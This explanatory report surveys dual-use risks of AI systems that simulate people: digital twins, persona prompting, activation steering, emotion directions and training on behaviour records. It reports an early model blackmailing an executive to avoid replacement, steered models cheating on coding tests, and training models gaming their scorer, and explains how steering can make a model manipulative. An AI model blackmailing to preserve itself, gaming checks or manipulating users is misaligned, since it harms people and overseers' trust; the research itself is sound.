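# Dual-use risks of AI systems that simulate human traits and behaviour

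## What are AI simulations of people, and what makes them dual-use?

An AI simulation of a person is a system built or instructed to reproduce how a person, a group or people in general feel, speak, decide or behave. Companies use these simulations to guess how customers will react to a product, researchers use them to try out surveys and policies, and many people talk with them for companionship, practice or advice. Nearly all current examples use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The simulations have many names, such as agents, twins, companions and clones, and "human simulation" covers them all.

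The same simulation can be used for opposite purposes. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) gives the example of a model of the crowd at a large event. Emergency planners can use it to find weak points and improve evacuation before a crisis, while an attacker can use it to work out how to cause the most disruption and harm. The paper's other example is a model of how immigrants in a country behave. One government might use it to compare how support policies affect jobs, schooling and housing, while another might use it to find the deportation strategy that immigrants are least able to avoid.

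*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a real example of the crowd model, a simulation of a university's graduation ceremony developed over 16 months with the university's emergency team. The final version had about 13,000 agents (software characters) representing students, relatives and the coordinators who direct the crowd. A language model chose what each agent would do and say, and ordinary rules moved the agents around the stadium. In a simulated severe-weather alert, opening one unused exit reduced by 23% the time it took 80% of the crowd to leave, while repositioning the coordinators made little difference. The university sent the exit proposal to a feasibility review and adopted two other proposals, one on training coordinators and one on separate procedures for different emergencies.

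Knowing where the crowd would jam and why helped the planners, and an attacker would want to know the same thing. The risk in this case is limited, however. Li and colleagues could check their model only against an ordinary ceremony with nobody in danger, and they needed the team's own knowledge of the event to make it believable. An outsider would have had much less information.

### Dual use

The older of the two meanings of "dual use" is technology with both civil and military uses. The export rules of the European Union and the United States use this meaning, according to Harris, Acton and Lin in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. It fits nuclear technology, which governments have tried to contain since shortly after 1945. Before then, Leó Szilárd, who discovered the nuclear chain reaction, had discussed with colleagues whether to keep their results secret, as *One Study, Two Paths*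 recounts. Other physicists published, and their discoveries led to the atomic bomb.

The newer meaning contrasts beneficial uses with harmful ones, whoever the user is. It comes from the life sciences, where policymakers' concern dates to 2001, according to *Dual-use decision making*. That year, Australian scientists engineered a strain of mousepox that killed every vaccinated mouse in their study. The work might have helped control rodent plagues, but mousepox is related to smallpox, and the same technique might have made a human virus deadlier. Later that year, someone mailed anthrax to senators and media figures in the United States, infecting 22 people and killing five. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) then described a dilemma in which the same technologies serve both "human betterment" and bioterrorism.

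Human simulation is dual-use in this second sense because the capability that makes a system useful for a good purpose also makes it useful to someone who means harm. Armies may well want such systems, but fraudsters and police states could also misuse them. The idea that knowledge of people can itself be dangerous is not new. *One Study, Two Paths* lists psychological research among the dual-use fields because it could help someone develop techniques of mind control.

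Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026) argue in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* that "dual-use" only describes what a technology could do, and that judging a use as right or wrong requires knowing who is using it, on whom and for what. They write about quantum devices, but their point also applies to simulations of people. In the deportation example, a government that runs the model may be acting lawfully, and its citizens may disagree about whether this is misuse.

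### How a language model comes to imitate people

A language model learns by guessing the next word or piece of a word in a passage. Its internal numbers are then adjusted to make the right answer more likely, and the process repeats an enormous number of times. People wrote most of the training text, often while arguing, consoling, bargaining or confessing, so a model that predicts the next line of an angry letter well has learned a good deal about how angry people write. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) builds on the idea that a model learns a wide range of human behaviour from its training text and can produce believable behaviour when given a specific enough description of a situation.

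After this first stage, a model will continue almost any text in almost any voice. Post-training then shapes how it behaves as an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers and reward the answers that they or other raters prefer, until it replies helpfully, declines some requests and keeps a fairly steady manner. That manner is the model's persona, meaning the character and traits it expresses. An operator can have the model adopt a different persona with a few lines of instruction, such as telling it to answer as a retired nurse who distrusts her insurer.

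Attempts to build artificial people are much older than language models. In the 1960s, the program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist with scripted replies, according to *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026). Game designers later wrote rules for the characters in games such as *The Sims*, and researchers built programs with explicit memories and hand-written procedures, some of which played pilots in air-combat training. These programs could do only what their designers had foreseen. Park and colleagues replaced the rules with a language model. They put 25 characters in a small simulated town and gave each a paragraph of biography and a running record of its experiences. The software retrieved relevant entries from this record, drew general conclusions from them and made plans. When the researchers made one character want to hold a Valentine's Day party, the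 characters spread the invitations over two simulated days and turned up together at the right time. Joon Sung Park, the first author, later co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of consumers. Its latest funding round, in July 2026, valued it at $2 billion, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026).

### Who is involved, and how close the likeness is

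*AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) defines terms for the people around a simulation. The target is the person or group that the system imitates, and can be fictitious. The interactor talks or deals with the simulation directly, while a spectator only watches or listens. The operator builds, deploys or runs it. In a fraud where software imitates a relative's voice and tells a family that there has been an accident, the relative is the target, the family member on the telephone is the interactor and the fraudster is the operator. One person can hold two of these roles, as when someone talks with a copy of their younger self.

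The roles help show who controls a simulation. A target may own it outright, have a say in parts of it, or not know that it exists. Olteanu and colleagues expect concerns about consent to be greater when an operator chooses a target without asking, as normally happens in fraud.

Fidelity is how closely a simulation's output matches what the target would say or do. Olteanu and colleagues separate the content of an imitation, meaning what the target might say or do, from its form, meaning how the target looks, sounds or writes. A survey simulation needs only content, while the telephone fraud depends heavily on form and may need only a few plausible sentences of content. They also observe that a poor likeness misrepresents its target, while a good one can take over the target's voice, style or work. They consider many of the ethical and legal concerns more likely to arise when the likeness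 is good. An invented companion has no original to match, so what matters is how human it seems, which their framework treats separately.

### Simulations that predict and simulations that converse

Some simulations of people are meant to predict behaviour. CVS Health (2026), the American pharmacy chain, describes using Simile's "agentic twins" to learn why patients stop taking their medicine. These are digital twins, simulations of individual real people made from data about them. More than 400,000 participants consented to provide the data, which consisted of 2.9 million responses. When the simulated patients were asked about missed medicine, their answers mentioned confusion, anxiety over the timing of refills and past frustrations. CVS says this took hours, while earlier research took weeks, and that it still tests ideas on real customers afterwards. Simile's head of product says the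 responses are between 85% and 99% accurate, depending on the scenario and the population.

The polling firm Gallup is more cautious about the same technology. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter describe agents that draw on in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of the firm's survey panel. Gallup is comparing the agents' answers with those of real respondents and will not use the agents for its published population estimates.

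A third predictive system, Centaur, comes from psychology. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a general model of human cognition. It is Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, further trained to predict the choices participants make in psychological experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that it predicts well but questions whether this makes it a theory of how the mind works. The dispute matters to psychologists but hardly to a would-be manipulator, who needs only accurate predictions.

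Other simulations exist to talk with people. Replika, a companion app, imitates its users' texting styles. Olteanu and colleagues report that when an update ruled out certain uses, some users were so distressed at losing their AI partners that the company restored some of the partners. They also describe "Grandpa Brian", an account on which Meta's software presented itself as a retired African-American entrepreneur with an entirely invented life. General-purpose assistants also belong in this group, even when nobody has asked them to play a character. Karami and colleagues examined 2,000 ChatGPT replies from a public collection, along with several older OpenAI models' answers to 100 prompts of their own, and found 17 kinds of human-like behaviour, including expressions of empathy and references to thinking. Their method was generous, since it counted even ordinary phrases such as "I apologize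 for the confusion", but the results do show how much human-like behaviour is present by default.

A predicting simulation mostly endangers its targets and people like them, who may never learn that anyone has modelled them, while a conversing simulation mostly endangers the interactor. The two kinds differ more in purpose than in how they are built, and a single system can both predict and converse. CVS staff, for example, ask their simulated patients follow-up questions, much as they would in an interview.

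### Reading people and influencing them

Both kinds of simulation borrow from the psychology of personality, where the standard scheme is the Big Five. It describes a person by five dimensions:

- openness, or curiosity and a taste for the new
- conscientiousness, or self-discipline and order
- extraversion, or sociability and energy
- agreeableness, or warmth and willingness to cooperate
- neuroticism, or proneness to worry and distress

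Questionnaires measure where people fall along each dimension, which is usually near the middle. An operator can use the scheme to specify a persona ("very agreeable, low in neuroticism") or to describe the person the AI is talking to.

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or intends. In the classic test, a child hears a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves it to a box. The child must say where Sally will look for the marble. A child who correctly answers "the basket" has distinguished Sally's mistaken belief from the facts. A tutor needs this ability to see what a pupil has misunderstood, and a swindler needs it to keep track of what the victim still believes.

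Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does, and much of it is harmless. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. Deception means leading someone to believe something false. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tries to get a patient to refill a prescription. It persuades if it explains what the medicine does and what tends to happen when people stop taking it. It manipulates if its operator has set it to send frightening messages late at night, when the patient is tired and alone, even if every message is true. It deceives if it poses as the patient's doctor. Deception is often used to manipulate, but it can also occur without any attempt to change someone's mind on a particular matter, as when a companion app lets a user go on thinking that a human is typing.

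### Misuse and honest error

Luo and colleagues warn that simulations can do serious harm through misuse or honest error, and they propose preconditions for policy use that are meant to address both. The graduation model is a small example of error. An early version included students and coordinators but no families, and the university used recordings of it to train coordinators before the 2025 ceremony. At the ceremony, relatives and friends made up more than half of the crowd, and the worst congestion formed near their seats as students went to find them. Nobody was harmed because no emergency occurred. Conversational systems can also cause unintended harm, for example when a lonely user grows dependent on a companion whose makers meant only to offer comfort.

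Deliberate misuse by an operator is the main subject from here on. The boundary between misuse and honest error is not always sharp. A company that learns its companion app is making people dependent, and leaves it unchanged because those people keep paying, has moved from error towards misuse. But the two problems need separate treatment, because fixing one can make the other worse. The usual way to fix honest error is to make the simulation more accurate by collecting more data about the people being simulated and checking the results more closely against what real people do. Li and colleagues did this when they added the families, and the new version better predicted where the crowd would jam, which would also have made it more useful to an attacker.

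## How are human traits built into a model?

An operator can make a model show a human trait by describing the trait in the model's instructions, altering its internal activity while it runs, or training it further on records of what people have said and done. Writing instructions requires only access to a chatbot. Altering internal activity requires a copy of the model whose internals the operator can access, and further training also requires data and specialised computers.

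### Describing the trait in a prompt

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to 18 models and then tried to change the scores by changing the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

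The researchers had to show that a questionnaire measures anything in a language model, which might answer at random, before they could claim to have changed a trait. They used two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, plus 11 tests of related matters such as aggression and creativity. To get varied answers from a single model, they presented each item with 1,250 combinations of a short biography ("I like to remodel homes"), an introductory phrase and a way of presenting the answer scale. They gave the model each item separately, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and recorded the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. This produced 523,750 answers per model.

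The researchers first checked reliability, or whether answers to items meant to measure the same trait agree with one another. A common statistic for this, Cronbach's alpha, is close to 1 when they do. Flan-PaLM 62B, a Google model with 62 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), had been post-trained to follow instructions. It averaged in the mid to high 0.90s on the reliability measures. The version without that post-training had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67, so its answers agreed poorly or not at all.

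Validity, meaning whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure, took three checks:

- The two questionnaires should agree about the same trait. Their average correlation was 0.90 for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, and about zero for the Llama 2 models that had not learned to follow instructions.
- A trait's score on one questionnaire should match the same trait on the other much better than it matches different traits. The researchers required an average gap of at least 0.40 between the correlations. GPT-4o passed with 0.48, and GPT-3.5 Turbo failed with 0.28.
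- Scores should relate to other tests as they do in people. Agreeable people tend to be less aggressive, for instance, and the larger instruction-trained models mostly reproduced this pattern.

All three checks compare questionnaire answers only with other questionnaire answers, so a model could pass them just by imitating how an agreeable person fills in forms. The later test on free text partly addresses this objection.

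To set a trait, the researchers collected 104 adjectives that mark its low or high end, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion. Adding qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" gave nine levels per trait. In 11 of the 12 models they tried, the scores followed the requested levels closely, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.80 (1 means the order matched perfectly). The size of the shift varied between models. On a scale of 1 to 5, where the largest possible shift is 4 points, Flan-PaLM 540B moved by 3.67 points between the lowest and highest settings, and the much smaller Mistral 7B Instruct by only 0.78.

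Setting all five traits at once was harder. When the prompt mentioned only agreeableness, the median agreeableness score of the small Flan-PaLM 8B ranged from 2.37 to 4.12. When the prompt also set the other four traits, it ranged only from 2.88 to 3.52. In the two best models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, the score for each trait still moved by at least 2.5 points on average.

For the free-text test, four of the larger models wrote social-media posts in the voice of 2,250 prompted profiles, and separate software estimated the writer's personality from the posts. The average correlation between the requested and estimated trait levels ranged from 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model. Posts from the most neurotic profiles were full of words such as "hate" and "depressed". The models' questionnaire scores also predicted the personality estimated from their posts better than people's scores do,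 with an average correlation of 0.67 against 0.38 in earlier research on humans. This comparison favours the models because their profiles ran from one extreme of each trait to the other, while most people are near the middle, and a wider range tends to raise a correlation by itself.

Serapio-García and colleagues warn that an operator could encourage undesirable behaviour by matching a model's persona to the listener's personality. They cite research in which messages matched this way were more persuasive. St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* reports their call for regulation and their suggestion that the questionnaires could help to audit models before release. The researchers showed that an operator can set the persona, but did not measure whether a matched persona persuades anyone.

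### Where prompting breaks down

A prompt changes how a model talks more reliably than it changes what the model decides. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-trained models tasks borrowed from psychology, including a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of whether a model would drop its answer to a moral dilemma after the user disagreed. Prompting a model to be agreeable sharply raised the agreeableness it reported on a questionnaire, but had no detectable effect on how often it gave way to the user. Across all the tasks, only about 24% of the links between reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

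Qwen3 235B, one of the larger models they tested, did better. Its links ran in the human direction 82% of the time, and it was the only model clearly above chance. Some other large models, such as GPT-4o at 68%, also scored somewhat higher than the small ones, so the weakness may shrink with size. Every model in that comparison is now well over a year old. This weakness matters less for telephone fraud, which depends mostly on form, than for forecasting what people will decide.

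Personality measurements are also unstable. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) collected more than two million responses from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters, and found instability at every model size, whatever remedy they tried. Scores shifted with paraphrasing, question order and the preceding conversation, according to the summary in Bin Tareaf's *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026). Even when *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) repeated the same questions to the same GPT-5-mini personas, 29.5% of the pairs of answers differed.

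Researchers disagree about how a long conversation affects the traits a model shows. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues tested seven models and found that earlier conversation made their answers more consistent. Part of the disagreement may come from what each team measured. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms through conversations of 18 turns. At intervals, each model filled in a symptom questionnaire about itself, and three other models rated the symptoms that showed in what it had said. On a 36-point scale, the self-reports moved by an average of 0.2 points or less between the sixth turn and the last, while the ratings of visible symptoms fell by 3.5 points for the high-symptom personas and 2.4 for the moderate ones. Among the high-symptom personas, the ratings fell most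 for GPT 5.1, by 5.5 points, and least for Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 1.6. The models' ratings seem reliable here, since five psychologists who rated a sample of 20 written narratives agreed closely with them.

The same experiment used three versions of the prompt, written to mean the same thing, and the choice of wording mattered mainly for the moderate persona. That persona averaged 15.1 on the questionnaire when the prompt described it with numerical ratings and 21.1 when the prompt used ordinary sentences. Scores for the low and high personas changed little with rewording. Wording explained less than 1% of the variation in scores between conversations because most of that variation came from the very large gap between the low and high personas.

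Drift does not always weaken a persona. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), the simulated patients' symptom scores barely changed from one fresh conversation to another, but rose over nine neutral exchanges in four of five models. Drift also depends on the subject of conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity through conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their default assistant persona while coding and writing, but moved well away from it when users worked through emotional troubles or asked about the model's own awareness, even though nobody was trying to change the persona. People bring these subjects to companion apps. A persona used in a telephone fraud that lasts a few minutes has much less time to drift.

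Despite these faults, prompting takes only a few lines of text and works on models whose internal workings the operator never sees. The operator can change the character as often as needed and can easily simulate large groups of people. Bin Tareaf ran 991 simulations of social networks with 100 members each, assigning every member a Big Five profile. Raising openness reduced polarisation in networks of agreeable characters but increased it in networks of disagreeable ones, so an operator cannot assume that each trait acts separately.

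### Steering the model's internal activity

Steering changes the numbers inside the model and leaves the prompt unchanged. A language model passes each piece of text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that piece. This list can be treated as a point in space, just as a pair of numbers marks a point on a map. Many traits correspond roughly to a direction in this space, so the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the model's words show the trait.

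Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain how to find the direction for a trait. One of their traits is "evil", which they define as actively harming or manipulating people. In their example, an evil character advises taking the cash from a neighbour's lost wallet before returning it. The researchers write one prompt that brings the trait out and another that suppresses it, and the model answers the same questions under both. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or fail to show the intended character. They record the model's activity at one layer while it produces the remaining answers, average it separately for each prompt, and subtract the average without the trait from the average with it. This largely cancels out what the two sets of answers share, such as their topics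 and grammar, and leaves the direction, called v. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same method for each of the Big Five traits, subtracting the average activity under a low-trait prompt from the average under a high-trait one.

To steer the model, the operator adds some of this direction to its activity as it writes:

h ← h + c·μ·v/‖v‖

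Here h is the list of numbers at the chosen layer, and the arrow means that the result on the right replaces it. The length of v is ‖v‖, so v/‖v‖ points the same way as v but has length 1. The average length of the model's activity at that layer is μ. The operator chooses c, which sets the size of the push as a fraction of μ. Scaling by μ makes values of c roughly comparable across models whose internal numbers differ in size.

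Suppose a model has only two numbers per layer, with h = (3, 4), v = (2, 0) and μ = 5. The length of v is 2, so v/‖v‖ = (1, 0). With c = 0.4, the push is 0.4 × 5 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), and the activity becomes (5, 4). With c = −0.4, the push is (−2, 0), and the activity becomes (1, 4). The sign of c alone determines whether the direction raises or lowers the trait, so a developer who finds the direction for manipulativeness in order to suppress it can also use it to make the model more manipulative.

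In a real model the lists contain thousands of numbers, and the software repeats the addition for every piece of text the model writes. The method still takes little computation because it needs no training, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues found each direction using 100 generated answers per prompt type. Their main model was OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. Usable directions for some traits appeared within the first 0.22% of the initial training on text. Directions taken from early copies also steered the finished assistant, so post-training had not erased them. But an operator needs access to the model's internal numbers, which rules out models available only through a company's website or a standard paid connection.

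Steering a model too strongly makes its writing incoherent. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, steered two open models towards six personas and found that coherence collapsed as they increased the strength, fastest when they were amplifying an extreme character. Standard tests can miss this damage. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5% for all but one of the personas, even at strengths where the models' ordinary writing had become incoherent. The researchers traced much of the persona to three attention heads, the components that move information between words in a passage. Steering only those three produced the persona with much less damage.

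Big Five traits are hard to steer reliably. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that trait directions worked well for detecting personality in a model's activity but unreliably for changing it, and that a personality described explicitly in the prompt consistently overrode the steering. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports that Bhandari and colleagues found that the Big Five directions depend on one another. In the two-number example, suppose the second number tracked a different trait. Steering along (2, 0) would leave that number at 4. Steering along v = (4, 3) at the same strength would move the activity to (4.6, 5.2), raising the second trait even if the operator wanted to change only the first.

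### Simulated emotion

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, used steering to study emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers began with 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text, which left one direction per emotion.

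The researchers varied a single number in otherwise identical messages to check that the directions tracked meaning as well as emotional words. In one message, a user mentions taking a dose of Tylenol, a common painkiller. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, activity increased along the "afraid" direction and fell along the "calm" direction. Similar emotions had similar directions, which varied mainly from pleasant to unpleasant and from intense to mild, much as psychologists find with emotions in people.

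The directions affected which activities the model chose. Sofroniew and colleagues gave it pairs of activities from a list of 64, asked it to choose one from each pair, and turned the choices into ratings like those used for chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering with the "blissful" direction while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.

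In one test for blackmail, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns from the company's messages that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that strengthening the model's representation of "desperate" while suppressing that of "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and that steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%. The released model rarely behaves like this, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026).

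The effects of changing an emotion were not simple, though. A moderate push towards anger increased blackmail, but a strong one led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail.

In another experiment, the model faced programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. Steering it towards "desperate" made it cheat more often by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem, sometimes while its text remained composed and methodical. Reducing "calm" also increased cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters. A model's tone therefore does not reliably show the internal state driving its behaviour, and a person talking with a steered model might not notice the steering.

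None of these experiments shows that Claude feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour like those of a person influenced by an emotion, and they state that this does not imply any subjective experience. The directions mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the current text, including the feelings of a character in a story, and the researchers found no lasting emotional state in the activity they measured.

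The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even "functional" is too strong a term. When a person is afraid, attention narrows, decisions speed up and the body prepares to act, and these changes persist for a while. They see no comparable reorganisation in Claude, only a learned concept of fear that alters what the model writes next. Their objection is about what counts as an emotion, and it does not undermine the blackmail figures. An operator who wants a model to act desperate or sound loving does not need it to feel desperation or love.

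### Training on records of human behaviour

Prompting and steering usually start from a model trained to be a pleasant assistant, which is poorly suited to imitating people who are bored, curt or stubborn. Han and colleagues compared six open models before and after such training. On questionnaires, the trained versions scored about 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread of scores) higher on openness, 0.5 higher on agreeableness and 1 lower on neuroticism. An operator can instead train a model on how people behave. Centaur, the model of choices in psychological experiments, was trained this way, but it covers only one kind of behaviour.

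*OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, combined 62 public datasets to cover many kinds of interaction. The datasets contain 21.4 million interactions, or about 10 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), and include people's conversations with chatbots, Reddit threads, film dialogue, online shopping and psychological experiments. Many records did not include the speaker's identity or goal. For these, the researchers used software to write a short description of the speaker's role, goal and style from only the first 60% of the conversation, so that the description would not reveal the ending.

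Training had three stages. In the first, the researchers trained a version of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, that had not yet been made into an assistant to predict the human side of these records. In a test on a smaller model, training without the descriptions of speakers made predictions 13% worse on the researchers' measure, with the largest losses in role-playing and social skills.

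In the second stage, the team trained 23 specialist models, one for each task in a set of tests it had assembled. Each specialist produced several answers, an automatic scorer rated them, and training made the better-rated answers more likely. In the third stage, the specialists answered many prompts, and the researchers used the best 58,702 answers to train the model from the first stage. They had tried training one model on all the tasks together, but its performance on some tasks improved slowly or stopped improving early.

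The average score over the 23 tests rose from 26.9 for the original model to 41.1 after the first stage and 64.6 for the final model. The final average is close to those of the much larger general models in the comparison, and the final model was best or tied for best on eight tests. The table shows the averages and the results of three individual tests, all scored out of 100.

| Model | Average of 23 tests | Conversation (UserLLM) | Social skills (Sotopia-Hard) | Theory of mind (Paratomi) |
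|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 26.9 | 31.0 | 21.4 | 19.0 |
| OdysSim after first stage | 41.1 | 49.5 | 45.6 | 72.0 |
| OdysSim, final | 64.6 | 90.1 | 49.2 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 31.9 | 99.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.5 | 57.6 | 32.4 | 90.0 |

The general models were still clearly better than OdysSim at theory of mind. OdysSim was better at sounding like a person and handling a social exchange than at working out what someone believes.

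Some of the gain may come from learning what earns a high score from the particular scorer used. On many tasks the scorer was a language model, and the researchers used the same one in training and in the final test. Specialist models learned to cheat during training. In simulated social encounters, one began adding statements to the dialogue saying that its relationship score should be perfect. On tasks where the scorer deducted points for mistakes, a specialist learned to give replies such as "I'm fine", which leave little to mark wrong. The team added a detector that penalised the first trick, cutting its frequency from between 20% and 25% to almost nothing. They also changed the scoring to discourage the second.

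Better evidence comes from a setting absent from the training data. The final model played the customer in 165 retail and airline service tasks, and the researchers compared its behaviour with that of real people doing the same tasks. On a measure of how customers react to the service agent, it scored 93.2, against 93.5 for real people. Its overall score was slightly lower than that of another general model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which agreed better with people's survey answers and came closer to their success rate.

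This method takes far more effort than prompting or steering, but smaller organisations can use it too. Each training run used eight H100 processors, a common type of AI chip, and the data were already public. Zhou and colleagues also released the trained model, so others can use it without repeating the work. They describe it as dual-use and list possible misuses, including impersonating real people, producing large amounts of tailored manipulative dialogue, and using simulated users to make products more engaging at the expense of users' welfare.

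They also warn against treating the model as a stand-in for any particular group. Its data come disproportionately from English-language websites and Western cultures, and a model that imitates average behaviour better may not imitate a specific population any better.

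## How well can a simulation predict real people, and how could that be misused?

Researchers can test a digital twin by asking it and the person it copies the same questions. The results depend heavily on which questions they ask and how they score the answers. A twin can score highly and still be nearly useless for telling one person from another. This weakness limits some kinds of misuse much more than others.

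### What the 85% figure means

The best-known test comes from Joon Sung Park, who also led the work on the simulated town. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, race, region, education and politics. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another project and adding its own follow-up questions. The questions covered people's life stories and their views on matters such as race and policing. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To build a twin of each person, the researchers put that person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate them.

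The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. They also filled in a Big Five questionnaire, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, because people are inconsistent and a twin can hardly be expected to match a person's answers more often than that person does. The participants' second answers to the survey questions matched their first 81.25% of the time.

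The twins matched people's original answers 68.85% of the time. The questions offered fewer than four possible answers on average, and guessing would have been right 27% of the time. Dividing 68.85% by 81.25% gives the paper's headline result of 85%. Twins built only from a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71% on the same ratio, so two hours of conversation added 14 points.

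In late 2026, Park and colleagues revised the study, using Claude Opus 5.5 and dropping 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. They also tried adding each person's other survey answers to the prompt and training a smaller open model on the participants' answers.

| Source of the answers | Match with the person's original answers | As a share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
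| Twin given demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model trained on participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The interview-only score hardly changed between the two versions, although the newer model is far more capable. The two sets of questions differ slightly, but the result suggests that the twins are limited mainly by missing information about the person. An interview directly answers about one survey question in ten and gives the model some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For instance, if someone mentions studying full-time, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work.

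The twins did much worse at predicting what people would do with money. On a scale from 0 to 1, their predictions of choices in the five games were off by 0.27 to 0.29, depending on what the prompt contained. People's own choices, made two weeks apart, differed by 0.21. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, so knowing someone's life story did not help predict these choices.

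Two of Park's co-authors also co-founded Simile, and a third holds shares in it. The team designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but made the revisions afterwards.

### The "funhouse mirrors" study

A team led from Columbia University got a much weaker result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). The researchers made a digital twin of each participant by giving GPT-4.1 all of that person's answers to an existing survey of more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning and economic preferences. In an earlier test on questions held back from the same survey, twins built from these data had scored 88% on a ratio like Park's.

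The researchers then invited the people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. For each outcome, the team calculated accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between twin's and person's answers) ÷ (length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, they differ by 1 out of a possible 6 points, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The team also calculated the correlation between twins' and people's answers to each question, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

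| What the model was given | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins and the demographic ones did not differ significantly in accuracy. Random answers scored 0.629, so an accuracy of 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds. Figures like the 85% to 99% that Simile quotes are hard to judge without knowing what a crude method would score on the same test. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur. The highest correlation from any version was 0.232.

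They identified five ways in which the twins distorted the people they copied:

- **Too little individuality.** The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- **Stereotyping.** A full twin's answers were closer to those of a twin given only demographic facts than to those of the real person.
- **Unequal accuracy.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
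- **Borrowed opinions.** Twins were more trusting of other people than their originals were, and more favourable to technology. They objected less to hiring by algorithm, for example.
- **Excessive rationality.** Twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly and avoided some common errors of judgement.

The last distortion had an exception. People tend to stick with a preselected option, and the twins did too in a famous experiment, but not in a newly designed one. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the famous experiment. Tests that reuse well-known studies can therefore make twins look more human than they are.

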